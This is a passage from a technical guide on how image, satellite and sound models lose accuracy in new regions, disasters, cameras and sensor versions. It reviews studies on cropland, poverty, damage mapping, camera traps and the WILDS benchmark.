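| Malawi | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Mali | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Rwanda | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Tanzania | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
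| Togo | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Uganda | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Zambia | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

None of the 11 maps scored best in every country. Esri's map had the highest score in Zambia and the lowest in Togo. In Mali it labelled every reference point as non-cropland and still had an accuracy of 97%, because only about 2% of the points were cropland.

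Part of the difference between countries comes from how common cropland is, since F1 falls when positive cases are rare. The maps' average accuracy, by contrast, was higher in Mali (92%) than in Rwanda (76%). But recall, the share of cropland points that the maps identified, does not depend directly on prevalence, and it also varied, averaging 72% in Rwanda, 51% in Tanzania and 44% in Mali. The standard errors on most of the F1 scores are large, often around 0.2, so small differences between two maps in one country mean little.

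All 11 maps agreed on cropland in fewer than 0.5% of each country's pixels. The share of pixels on which the maps split almost evenly is more informative, because a single poor map can prevent unanimous agreement, and one of the maps dates from 2009. That share ranged from 2.9% in Mali to 24.0% in Rwanda. Much of the disagreement was along the edges of farmland.

The maps also define cropland differently. WorldCover and GLAD exclude perennial woody crops, while GFSAD includes coffee, tea and rubber plantations. A coffee farm can therefore count as an error even when the map is correct by its own definition. When choosing a map, it helps to check how it defines cropland before looking at its score.

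Kerner and colleagues suggest that models fitted to one region tend to do better than a single global model, but the evidence is mixed. Two global maps, Esri and Dynamic World, did badly in most countries, while another, WorldCover, tied with GLAD for the highest average F1. Unlike all the other maps, Esri and Dynamic World classify a single image or composite, so they cannot use changes in a field over the growing season. That may explain their low scores better than their global training does.

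A map's age mattered less than its location. Among maps made within five years of the reference data, the correlation between F1 and the gap in years was only 0.06. The study did not compare any map with a locally trained model, so it does not show how much of the maps' uneven performance comes from distribution shift.

Kerner and colleagues advise users to build a test set for their own region and purpose. Where cropland is as rare as in Mali, a simple random sample of 500 points would include only about 10 on cropland, so a recall estimate of 44% would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Sampling more heavily where existing maps disagree, then weighting the results to match the whole area, gives a better estimate for the same work.

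### Poverty maps that mostly separate town from country

Governments and aid agencies have used satellite poverty maps to choose which areas receive money in countries including Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Aiken and colleagues tested how well such maps rank places by wealth in ten countries. They summarised each area's images as a list of numbers and fitted a linear model to survey data from 75% of the areas in a country. They tested the model on the other 25%, and repeated the fitting and testing with 100 random splits.

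The rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone, and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. (A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.) In every country, at least one of the urban and rural correlations was more than 0.09 below the national figure. Yeh and colleagues had already reported this pattern in pooled data from several African countries.

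The likely reason is that towns are easy to recognise from above and usually richer than the countryside. In the eight countries other than India and the United States, whether an area was urban had a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.77 with its wealth. A satellite model trained only to recognise towns had a correlation with wealth 0.07 to 0.26 lower than the wealth model's, so in some of these countries it ranked areas almost as well. The pneumonia model similarly ranked patients partly by hospital. Recognising towns is useful for a national wealth map, but it does not help to tell which of two villages is richer.

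Some of the fall occurs because areas within one group differ less in wealth than areas across the country, so errors of the same size disturb their ranking more. The ranking is still less reliable for an agency that has to choose among villages. When Aiken and colleagues simulated aid programmes for the poorest 20% of areas, selection was less accurate within urban or rural areas than nationwide.

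The models also tended to underestimate wealth in urban areas and overestimate it in rural ones, so some rural areas could miss out on aid. Adjusting the average prediction for each group reduced the bias in some settings but required reliable records of which areas were urban.

Each of these tests used a single country, so they do not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is applied in another. In India and the United States, the correlation between wealth and urbanisation was only about 0.3, so a model trained in a country where the two are closely correlated would probably rank areas less accurately there. Before using a poverty map from a model trained in another country, an agency should score it separately within towns and within the countryside, and compare it with a rule that only separates town from countryside.

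### Damage detectors in a new disaster

After an earthquake or a storm, rescue teams need to know quickly which buildings are still standing. A model that compares satellite images from before and after the disaster can help, but each new disaster happens in a new place and often causes a new kind of damage.

Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, tested two neural networks on xBD, a dataset of 22,068 satellite images taken before and after 19 disasters. They trained on 11 disasters and tested both on other images from those 11 and on the remaining eight. Their overall score combines F1 for finding buildings with F1 for grading the damage:

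| | Familiar disasters | New disasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, overall | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| ResNet50, finding buildings | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50, grading damage | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Dual-HRNet, overall | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Dual-HRNet, finding buildings | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Dual-HRNet, grading damage | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Both networks still found most buildings, and nearly all of the drop in performance came from grading the damage. They performed almost equally on familiar disasters but very differently on new ones, so the usual test on familiar disasters would not have shown which to choose.

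More varied training data seemed to help. When Benson and Ecker held out only two or three disasters at a time and trained on the rest, the overall score on new disasters rose to 0.60 for ResNet50 and 0.67 for Dual-HRNet. The test disasters were grouped differently, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

Benson and Ecker also tried a fix that needs images of the new disaster but no labels. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using averages and variances from the training images. They recalculated these statistics on images of the new disaster. During training, they had also filled each batch with images from a single disaster, so that the signals were normalised with one disaster's statistics at a time. These two changes, combined with averaging the network's weights over the last stages of training, raised the score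 on the eight new disasters from 0.44 to 0.59 for ResNet50 and from 0.61 to 0.68 for Dual-HRNet. The gains were only 0.05 and 0.01 when the networks had trained on more disasters.

*A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) reports that the winning model from the xView2 competition, which used xBD, also generalised poorly, as did a simplified version of it. Performance fell most for minor and major damage, which are hard to tell apart even in places covered by the training data.

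The BRIGHT Challenge of 2026, described in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), was a stricter and larger test. Teams received an ordinary image from before each disaster and a radar image from after it, because radar works through cloud and at night. Their models had to outline every building and classify it as intact, damaged or destroyed. The organisers scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with correct classes and accurate outlines. The teams trained their models on 14 disasters and competed first on held-out images from the same disasters, then on images of a 2025 wildfire in California and a 2025 hurricane in Jamaica.

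The team that led on familiar disasters scored 0.513 on them and 0.069 on the two new ones. The eventual winner scored 0.182 on the new disasters, and the organisers' baseline fell from 0.184 to 0.021. The rank correlation between the two stages was only 0.35, so a team's rank on the familiar disasters was a poor predictor of its rank on the new ones.

The fall probably has several causes. Teams could submit up to 20 entries a day in the first stage, which let them tune their models to that test set. The new disasters also had a different mix of damage. In the wildfire images, 65% of the buildings were destroyed, while in the hurricane images 55% were damaged but standing. No model was trained on the new disasters for comparison, so we can't tell how much harder they were inherently. But a fall this large across all the teams is strong evidence that current damage detectors do not transfer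 reliably.

The winning team also had a week in the final stage to adapt its model to the new images, which it did by training on the model's own predictions for them. Rescuers might not have that time, and a model that has to produce a map within hours could do worse.

Some methods improve performance more on new disasters than on familiar ones. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports that changes to one network improved performance by 0.8% to 5% on familiar disasters and by up to 27% on unseen ones. A developer who tested only on familiar disasters might have judged the gains too small to justify the changes.

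### The Sentinel-2 offset of January 2022

Sometimes the ground stays the same and the numbers in the file change. Sentinel-2 images store the brightness of each pixel as a whole number. Until January 2022, dividing that number by 10,000 gave the reflectance, the share of light that the surface reflects. ESA's *Level 2A Algorithms and Products* explains that, from 25 January 2022, a new version of the processing software (baseline 04.00) shifted the whole scale. The new formula is

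reflectance = (pixel value + offset) / 10,000,

where the offset is −1,000 in every band.

ESA made the change because very dark surfaces, such as deep water, can produce slightly negative values after processing. The old format could not store these and clipped them to a minimum, which lost information.

Software that ignores the offset makes every surface look brighter by 0.10. This matters little for a bright roof but a lot for dark surfaces. Take a healthy crop that reflects 40% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light. The vegetation index NDVI, which many crop models use, is (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red):

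| | Near-infrared value | Red value | NDVI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old format | 4,000 | 500 | 0.78 |
| New format, offset applied | 4,000 | 500 | 0.78 |
| New format, offset ignored | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.54 |
| Offset applied twice | 3,000 | −500 | 1.40 |

If a model classifies a field as dense crop only when its NDVI is above 0.6, the field disappears from the model's map in late January 2022. A series of images would show a sudden loss of vegetation that never happened. Neural networks that subtract each image's own mean are partly protected, because the subtraction cancels a constant, but networks that use fixed averages from older training images are not protected.

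Users have run into this problem. In the forum thread *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and harmonizeValues*, one user traced unexpectedly low NDVI to a missing offset. Another, in *Sentinel-2 MSI Level-1c Band 10 values*, was slow to find the likely cause because the error was less visible in the other bands.

Users also risk applying the offset twice, because some suppliers correct the images before passing them on. The data service Sentinel Hub told users in a notice, *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and dnFormat*, that its reflectance values would stay the same. In *Offset applying on Element84 products*, a user asked whether a program was subtracting the offset from images that already had the correction.

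A deployer can check for both errors:

1. Read the offset from each image's metadata, where ESA lists it under "Product_Image_Characteristics". The field is BOA_ADD_OFFSET for Level-2A and RADIO_ADD_OFFSET for Level-1C. The date is a less reliable guide, since agencies reprocess old images. Published dates also differ: the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, which supplies images after disasters, gives 29 September 2021 for the upgrade.
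2. Find out whether the supplier has already applied the offset.
3. Leave pixels with a value of 0 alone. They still mean "no data", and subtracting 1,000 would turn them into a false reflectance of −0.10.
4. Plot the reflectance of something that hardly changes, such as a deep lake or a large roof, before and after January 2022. A jump of about 0.10 upwards means that the offset is missing, and a drop of the same size suggests that the software has applied it twice.
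5. Look for NDVI values above 1 over vegetation, which are impossible with non-negative reflectances.

Developers should also make this check when preparing training data. If they mix corrected and uncorrected images, an image's brightness indicates roughly when ESA processed it, and a model could use that as a shortcut.

### The area of applicability

A deployer with no labels from a new region can still check whether its pixels resemble the training data. Meyer and Pebesma proposed a method for this in 2021, in *Predicting into unknown space?*. It marks out the area of applicability, the part of a map where a model's cross-validation error should still be a fair guide to its real error. It works on predictors such as rainfall, elevation and satellite bands:

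1. Put all predictors on the same scale by subtracting each one's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, so that differences in influential predictors count for more.
3. For each new pixel, find the distance to the most similar training point, measured in predictor values and not in kilometres.
4. Divide that distance by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index, which is 0 for a pixel identical to a training point.
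5. Calculate the same index for every training point, but compare each point only with training points from other cross-validation folds. The largest value, after removing outliers, is the threshold.
6. Count new pixels at or below the threshold as inside the area of applicability, and the rest as outside.

Suppose rainfall is three times as important as elevation in a model. A new pixel differs from its nearest training point by 0.5 standard deviations in rainfall and 2 in elevation. After weighting, these become 1.5 and 2, and the distance is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If training points are 4 apart on average, the index is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63. If the threshold is 0.40, the pixel is outside the area where the cross-validation error can be trusted.

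The threshold depends on how the developer makes the folds. With random folds, most training points have a close match in another fold, so the threshold is low and the area small. Holding out whole regions raises the threshold and enlarges the area, but it usually raises the cross-validation error too. Either choice can be reasonable as long as the area and the error come from the same folds.

The method can detect unfamiliar inputs, but not a change in what a familiar input indicates. For example, metal roofs may be inside the area of applicability even where they no longer indicate wealth. The method also can't account for differences that the predictors don't measure, such as soil quality in a model that has no soil data.

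### GeoSpot

GeoSpot, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, compares whole regions instead of single pixels. It uses optimal transport, a way of measuring how far one collection of points is from another. It finds the matching between two countries' images that gives the smallest total distance between matched images, and uses that total as the distance between the countries.

In its simplest form, the cost of matching two images is

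cost = λ × (difference between the images) + (1 − λ) × (difference between their locations),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose each country has two images, one of a farm and one of a town. Matching farm with farm costs 0.1 and town with town 0.3, while the crossed matches cost 0.6 and 0.7. The cheapest plan is to match like with like, at an average cost of 0.2, so the countries are 0.2 apart.

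Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between locations in kilometres, but also with location encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn latitude and longitude into a description of what a place is like. GeoCLIP was trained on Flickr photographs, and SatCLIP on satellite images. With λ = 0, the method needs only coordinates, so a deployer could use it before buying any images of the new region.

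To test whether the distance predicts a loss of accuracy, Zhang and colleagues trained one model per country. For each pair of countries, they compared the imported model with the local one on the same test images:

relative loss = (accuracy of imported model − accuracy of local model) / accuracy of local model.

If the local model is right 60% of the time and the imported one 45%, the relative loss is −25%. This is a test-to-test comparison, so harder images in one country should not distort the result much. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation between GeoSpot distance and loss, for the land-use images of FMoW-WILDS and for two collections of ordinary photographs:

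| What the distance uses | FMoW-WILDS | Geo-YFCC | GeoDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images only | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP locations only | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Images and GeoCLIP locations | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| SatCLIP locations only | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Plain geographic distance | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Geographic distance was the weakest predictor of the loss in all three collections, so the nearest country with labels is not always the best source of training data. GeoCLIP's coordinates predicted the loss on satellite images better than the images did, which is surprising because GeoCLIP was trained on Flickr photographs.

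In the best result for satellite images, a straight line through the GeoCLIP distances accounts for only 41% of the variation in loss, so GeoSpot is better for ranking candidate countries than for predicting the accuracy in any one country. The satellite test also covered only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images. Results may differ in countries with few labels, where people most need such a forecast.

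Zhang and colleagues also used the distances to choose training countries. When training was limited to 2,000 photographs from Geo-YFCC, the chosen countries gave better models for China, Brazil and the United States than countries picked at random. The best set for Brazil included Argentina and Colombia but also France and Portugal. Zhang and colleagues did not run this experiment on satellite images.

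Neither GeoSpot nor the area of applicability uses labels, so neither can detect a change in which label goes with a given image. An uncorrected offset like the one in Sentinel-2 data changes the predictors and could push pixels outside the area of applicability, but it would not change a GeoSpot distance based only on coordinates.

### Foundation models in unseen regions

Developers have released dozens of geospatial foundation models, pretrained on large collections of satellite or aerial images, and promote them as suitable for many regions and sensors, but there is still little evidence for this. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reviews damage-mapping methods up to recent foundation models and concludes that unseen events and regions are still an open problem. In the BRIGHT Challenge, teams could use any public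 pretrained model, and the best score on new disasters was still only 0.182.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. On four classification datasets, the two groups were about equally accurate on clean images. Under simulated cloud and other image faults, the satellite networks were no more stable and became more overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues call such faults a near shift and a move to a distinctly different region a far shift. They did not test the far shift, so their result is only indirect evidence about new regions, but it gives no reason to assume that satellite pretraining protects a model there.

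Published scores are not a good basis for choosing between geospatial foundation models. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on these models, which found 46 cases where reported accuracies for the same model on the same benchmark differed by more than ten points. None of the papers measured calibration, so a deployer who needs reliable probabilities has to check calibration with labels from the new region. Some developers hold out whole continents when they evaluate a model. A deployer should ask for those scores, and for the score of a model pretrained on ordinary photographs and tested on the same split.

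## Moving a wildlife recognition model to a new site

A camera trap usually stays strapped to the same tree or post for months, so the same background fills most of the frame in thousands of pictures. The camera also photographs whichever animals live nearby. If most pictures from a camera beside a stream show raccoons, a model can get most of them right by recognising the stream. This shortcut keeps working on new pictures from the same camera but fails at another stream where most of the visitors are deer.

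### Familiar and unfamiliar cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found that none of the earlier camera-trap studies they reviewed had reported results at unseen cameras. They took 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, trained a classifier on ten of the cameras, and tested it on those ten and on nine others. All the cameras were in one region, so the species were much the same. At the familiar cameras, the training images came from even days and the test images from odd days, which kept the seasons matched. The error rates on images containing animals were:

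| What the classifier received | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole images, using the most confident prediction in each burst | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped images, using the most confident prediction in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The error rate roughly doubled at new cameras in every row. Cropping cut the gap for single images from 22 points to 11, as we would expect if the background had been misleading the classifier. But the error still more than doubled with crops, so the background was not the only cause. New cameras can also differ in lighting, viewing angle and type of flash, and cropping does not remove those differences.

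Adding training images from the same ten cameras did little to improve accuracy on crops from new cameras, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

Later work found a similar loss in other places. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (2020), Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues trained six networks on images from 36 locations in Canada. The best one was right 95.6% of the time at locations it had trained on and 68.7% of the time at others. In 2019, Tabak and colleagues had reported a smaller drop. Schneider and colleagues attribute the difference to Tabak's study using millions of training images, which covered many more backgrounds, and testing at only one new location.

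Moving a model to another continent also changes the species it must recognize. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a model adapted to African camera-trap images had an accuracy of 84.8% on African images and 16.2% on images from the United States. The American images also contained species absent from the training set, so the drop does not measure the effect of new backgrounds alone.

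### Finding the animal before naming it

Beery, Van Horn and Perona also trained detectors to draw a box around each animal without identifying its species. The better detector had a mean average precision of 0.78 at familiar cameras and 0.71 at new ones. Using the most confident detection from each burst raised these figures to 0.86 and 0.85. Finding an animal transferred much better than identifying its species, perhaps because animals of many species stand out from a background in similar ways.

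Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) describe a working two-stage method in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. A general animal detector, now known as MegaDetector, finds the animals in each picture. A classifier trained on a smaller set of labelled images from the new region then identifies the animal in each cropped detection. Pictures without a detection count as empty, so nobody has to look through them. Later versions of MegaDetector also detect people and vehicles.

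The error rates above are evidence for cropping, but they come from boxes drawn by hand, and an automatic detector will make some mistakes. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) also cites a large 2024 comparison by Gadot and colleagues, in which classifying detector crops instead of whole images improved macro F1 by around 25%.

Cropping does not help when the classifier has no label for a species. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of automated identification in Colombia, warns that a classifier without an "unknown" option may assign such an animal to the most similar species on its list. This is a serious problem for surveys meant to discover which species live in an area.

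### SpeciesNet and regional models in Africa

SpeciesNet is a global classifier trained on more than 65 million images, with over 2,000 labels. It uses MegaDetector to find animals, rules out species that do not live in the country where the image was taken, and gives a broader label, such as a genus or family, when its confidence is low.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared it with three regional models on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. One, DeepFaune-SSA, combines MegaDetector with a classifier for 33 African species and groups. The other two find and name animals in a single step and were trained on the same regional data.

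| | Images with an animal found | Correct species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFaune-SSA (two stages) | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet (two stages) | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x (single step) | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x (single step) | 75.5% | 54.7% |

The single-step models missed the animal in about a quarter of images. SpeciesNet found nearly all the animals but named a species in only 57% of images. When it named one, it was right 93.6% of the time. In another 31.7% of images it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. A broad label isn't enough for an alarm that has to go off for one particular species, but it could still save a biologist much of the sorting.

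The test favoured DeepFaune-SSA, which Fergus helped to develop. The test images all had labels on that model's list, so none were empty or showed an unlisted species. The comparison with the single-step models also does not isolate the effect of the two-stage design, because MegaDetector was trained to find animals on millions of additional images.

### Fine-tuning for Britain

DeepFaune, a French classifier for European wildlife, uses one label, "squirrel", for all squirrels. In Britain, the red squirrel is a protected native and the grey squirrel an invasive species, so conservation workers need to tell them apart. In his October 2026 study, Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune on 28 British classes and tested the result on 20,212 images from a citizen-science project, including 2,857 empty ones. Version 1.2 of his model started from an older DeepFaune classifier and version 1.3 from the latest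 one.

He scored the models first on exact species and then at DeepFaune's level of detail, where "squirrel" was correct for either kind. Some contributors' pictures had also been in his training archive, so he repeated the comparison on 1,850 images from contributors with no known overlap.

| | Exact species | DeepFaune's level of detail | DeepFaune's level of detail, no known overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
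| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

Fine-tuning mainly gave the model more useful labels. It did not make it better at recognising animals than the latest DeepFaune, and the small differences between the two models in the last column are well within the margin of error. Test results for the more useful labels were also mixed. The test set had only three pictures of red squirrels, all from one burst, and both British models labelled them as grey squirrels.

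The extra labels also created new mistakes. Version 1.2 labelled 407 roe deer images as fallow deer, although the test contained no fallow deer. Both versions reported an animal in 29.7% of the empty images, compared with 11.3% for DeepFaune and 7.4% for SpeciesNet. Fergus traces this to false detections, which his classifier had to assign to another class because it had no "empty" label.

Fine-tuning needed few labels. With a tenth of the training crops, an average of about 150 per class, version 1.2's method averaged 88.7% accuracy at DeepFaune's level of detail, compared with 87.9% using all 42,719. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues found that species with fewer than 500 training images had low and very variable recall, even at familiar locations. Fergus had the advantage of a network already trained on European wildlife, and his smaller sets were random samples from the whole archive.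 The same number of pictures from one or two cameras would probably be less useful.

### A difficult region in Japan

Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SATOYAMACT*, collected 12,642 cropped images of animals from three Japanese regions, about three-quarters of them taken at night in infrared. They trained a simple classifier on the features of BioCLIP, a foundation model for biology, using two regions for training and the third for testing. On five common species, it was right 83.9% of the time in Mie, 81.6% in Shizuoka and only 59.3% in Wakayama. Wakayama was also the hardest region for three other models and for several training methods designed for unseen domains.

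The team attributes this to a shift between regions, but some of the difficulty seems to come from the Wakayama images themselves. When they trained on Wakayama images and held out one camera position at a time, accuracy still ranged from 47% to 76%, so other images from the same region brought no clear improvement. Better features did help. A classifier using DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, reached 80.3% in Wakayama without any training images from there.

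In Wakayama, the model sometimes labelled hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as deer with 97% to 99% confidence. A team that reviewed only low-confidence predictions would miss these errors.

### StreamTrap: the same camera, later in the year

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on the first labelled pictures from a new camera can make the model worse at recognising species at that camera a month later.

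Their benchmark, StreamTrap, covers 546 cameras from 17 public datasets. Each camera has more than 1,000 images taken over at least six months. They divided each camera's images into periods of about 30 days, trained on all the labelled images up to the end of one period, and tested on the next. They cropped the images with MegaDetector. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of each species' accuracy.

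They first used BioCLIP 2, a newer version of BioCLIP, without training it on the site. It compares a picture with the names of the species expected there and chooses the closest match. Its balanced accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. A team with a camera in the first group may not need to train anything, but it can't reliably know this without labels. The model's average confidence was only moderately correlated with its accuracy, and many cameras did not fit the pattern.

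Jeon and colleagues then examined 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies:

| | Average balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| BioCLIP 2 without site training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on past images | 53.2% |
| Better recipe, trained on past images | 82.2% |
| Better recipe, trained on images from every period | 90.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras. One reason is that a camera photographs only the animals that happen to pass it. Across the benchmark, the two most common classes supplied about 71% of a camera's images on average, while the two rarest had about 49 images between them. For each image, ordinary training raises the score of the correct species and lowers the scores of all the others. If a species is absent during the training months, its score is only ever lowered, so the model may fail to recognise it when it appears later.

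The mix of species also changes over time, as do vegetation, light and weather. To measure the change in species, the team added up how much each species' share of the images changed from one period to the next, then averaged these totals over all the periods. Suppose a camera's pictures are 70% deer, 20% boar and 10% fox in May, and 30%, 50% and 20% in June. The shares change by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.8. A total of 0 means no change, and 2 means a completely different set of species. Two of the team's example cameras averaged 0.12 and 0.77.

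Change over time cannot be the only cause. Even after ordinary fine-tuning on images from every period, and so from all the seasons, the model did worse than BioCLIP 2 without fine-tuning at 214 of the 546 cameras. Training on so few pictures of the rarer species seems to damage abilities the model already had.

The better recipe has two parts. LoRA freezes the original network and trains only small added matrices, which protects more of its existing knowledge. Balanced softmax corrects for unequal numbers of images by calculating each probability during training as

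probability of species *y* = *n*(*y*) × exp(score of *y*) / sum over all species *c* of *n*(*c*) × exp(score of *c*),

where *n* is the number of training images of a species. Suppose there are 900 deer images and 100 fox images. If the network gives deer and fox equal scores, the formula makes deer nine times as likely. To fit a fox picture, the network therefore has to raise the fox score enough to overcome that handicap. The software then leaves the counts out when the model is in use, so deer no longer have a head start. A species with no training images drops out of the sum, which means that training no longer directly lowers its score.

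In a test with images from every period, each part alone improved on ordinary fine-tuning by less than one point, but using both together gave a large gain.

The paper describes the recipe as consistently better than no site training, but its table shows lower accuracy with the recipe at five of the 20 cameras. BioCLIP 2's accuracy rose by 6 to 27 percentage points at the eight cameras where it had started lowest, at about 70% or less, but barely changed on average at the other twelve. A team with limited time should therefore train for the sites where the model does poorly without site training, and probably skip the others.

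Deciding when to update is harder. On eight cameras with more than a year of images, the model averaged 76.2% with no site training, 73.1% when training stopped a quarter of the way through, and 82.7% when it stopped three-quarters of the way through. The team tested each version on the periods that remained, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Simple rules based on the model's confidence or image features were about as good as guessing at predicting whether an update would help. A sensible precaution is to keep the old model, label some pictures from the latest month, and switch only if the new model does better on them.

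These results probably make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the team gave the model a list of the species expected at each camera, used only images with a confident detection, and scored the rarest species separately.

### Sound recorders

Models that identify birds by sound, such as BirdNET and Google's Perch, face a similar problem. Many of their training recordings come from people who pointed a microphone at one singing bird and labelled the file with its species. A recorder left in a forest picks up distant birds, several species at once, insects, wind and rain. BirdSet, a benchmark for these models, reproduces this shift by providing recordings of individual birds for training and field soundscapes for testing.

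Field recordings differ from training clips in how often a species is present, as well as in sound quality. Most training clips contain a bird that somebody wanted to record, while a field recorder may run for hours without picking up a particular species. Ten hours of sound contain 12,000 three-second clips. If a model wrongly reports an absent species in 0.1% of them, it will produce about 12 false records. A good score on clear recordings is therefore weak evidence that a detection in the field is real. A team can listen to a sample of detections at different confidence scores and set a separate threshold for each species, but it should check the thresholds again in a noisier habitat.

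### When errors distort ecological estimates

Ecologists use pictures to learn which species live in an area, how many sites each one uses, when it is active or whether it is becoming more common. They rarely need every picture labelled correctly, but an error rate that is harmless for one of these questions can ruin the answer to another.

Suppose a survey has 100 cameras that take 1,000 pictures each, and a rare cat visits 20 of the cameras. If each of those 20 photographs the cat ten times and the model misses half of the pictures that show it, the chance of missing all ten at a given camera is about 1 in 1,000. The survey would still find the cat at nearly all 20 cameras. But if the model also wrongly reports the cat in 0.1% of other pictures, a camera that the cat never visited has a 63% chance of at least one false record (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). About 50 of the other 80 cameras would appear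 to have the cat, and the survey would put it at about 70% of sites instead of 20%.

This calculation assumes that errors occur independently. In practice, they might cluster at one camera, where the model misclassifies the same oddly shaped stump hundreds of times. Clustering would produce fewer false sites, but each would look more convincing.

A count of species is even more sensitive to errors, because one false record can add a species to the list. In Fergus's British test, version 1.3 wrongly labelled 242 images as muntjac, a small introduced deer, and missed the only three images that did show muntjac. Someone relying on these labels would correctly conclude that muntjac were present, but would have no correct record of where.

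A model with a high error rate can still measure trends correctly if the rate stays constant. If the number of deer pictures rises from 1,000 to 1,200 and the model finds 80% of them in both years, the count rises from 800 to 960, which is also a 20% increase. But if taller vegetation lowers the model's recall to 60% in the second year, the count falls by 10%, to 720. Changes in recall can distort activity patterns in the same way. If a model finds 90% of animals by day and 60% by night, an animal that is equally active at both times will appear more active by day. A team should therefore check recall separately for each year, habitat or time of day before comparing them.

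### What a field team should label first

The team should first label a random sample of pictures from every new camera, including pictures the detector marks as empty. These labels show which cameras the model already handles well and whether it is missing animals altogether. The team should keep some of the labeled pictures out of training to compare models later.

A team should next check the records that could change a conclusion. For a rare species, it should check the reported pictures at each camera until it finds one that shows the species or has checked them all. In the survey above, the model would make about 80 false reports at the cameras without the cat, so the team could correct the estimate by looking at little more than 100 of the 100,000 pictures.

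Once the model has some local labels, its confidence helps show which of the remaining pictures to check. Inoshita and colleagues had experts label 1,000 representative crops from their videos, trained a classifier on these and on labelled photographs, and used it to label the other 6,906 video crops. The experts then corrected 68% of the labels with a confidence below 50%, but only about 1% of those at 90% or above. Some confident predictions are still worth checking, especially for the most common species, because the hares and boar labelled as deer would be among them.

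The images labeled for training should cover as many cameras, seasons and species as possible. A few pictures of a fox from each of ten cameras will probably help more than a hundred from one camera that shoots in bursts, because the fox, the lighting and the background hardly change within a burst.

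## Benchmark collections of real-world shifts

Each study so far has tested a few models on one kind of shift. People who develop training methods need to compare many methods across many shifts, using the same data splits and scoring. Koh and colleagues built WILDS for this purpose, and several later collections have similar aims. A supplier may also quote a score on one of these collections as evidence that a model is fit for use at a new site, but such a claim needs more caution.

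### How WILDS was built

Many recent benchmarks had used synthetic shifts, such as recoloured digits, or unlikely ones, such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field and chose datasets that met three criteria:

1. The shift causes a large drop in performance under standard training, which minimises the average error over all training examples.
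2. The data split and the score reflect a realistic use of the model.
3. The problem is hard but possible to solve. The training data come from several domains and record which domain each example belongs to, so a method has a chance to learn how domains differ.

Of the ten datasets, iWildCam contains the camera-trap photographs, Camelyon17 the tumour slides, FMoW the land-use images and PovertyMap the African wealth data. GlobalWheat contains the images of wheat fields, and RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different laboratory batches. The other four cover molecules, online comments, product reviews and program code.

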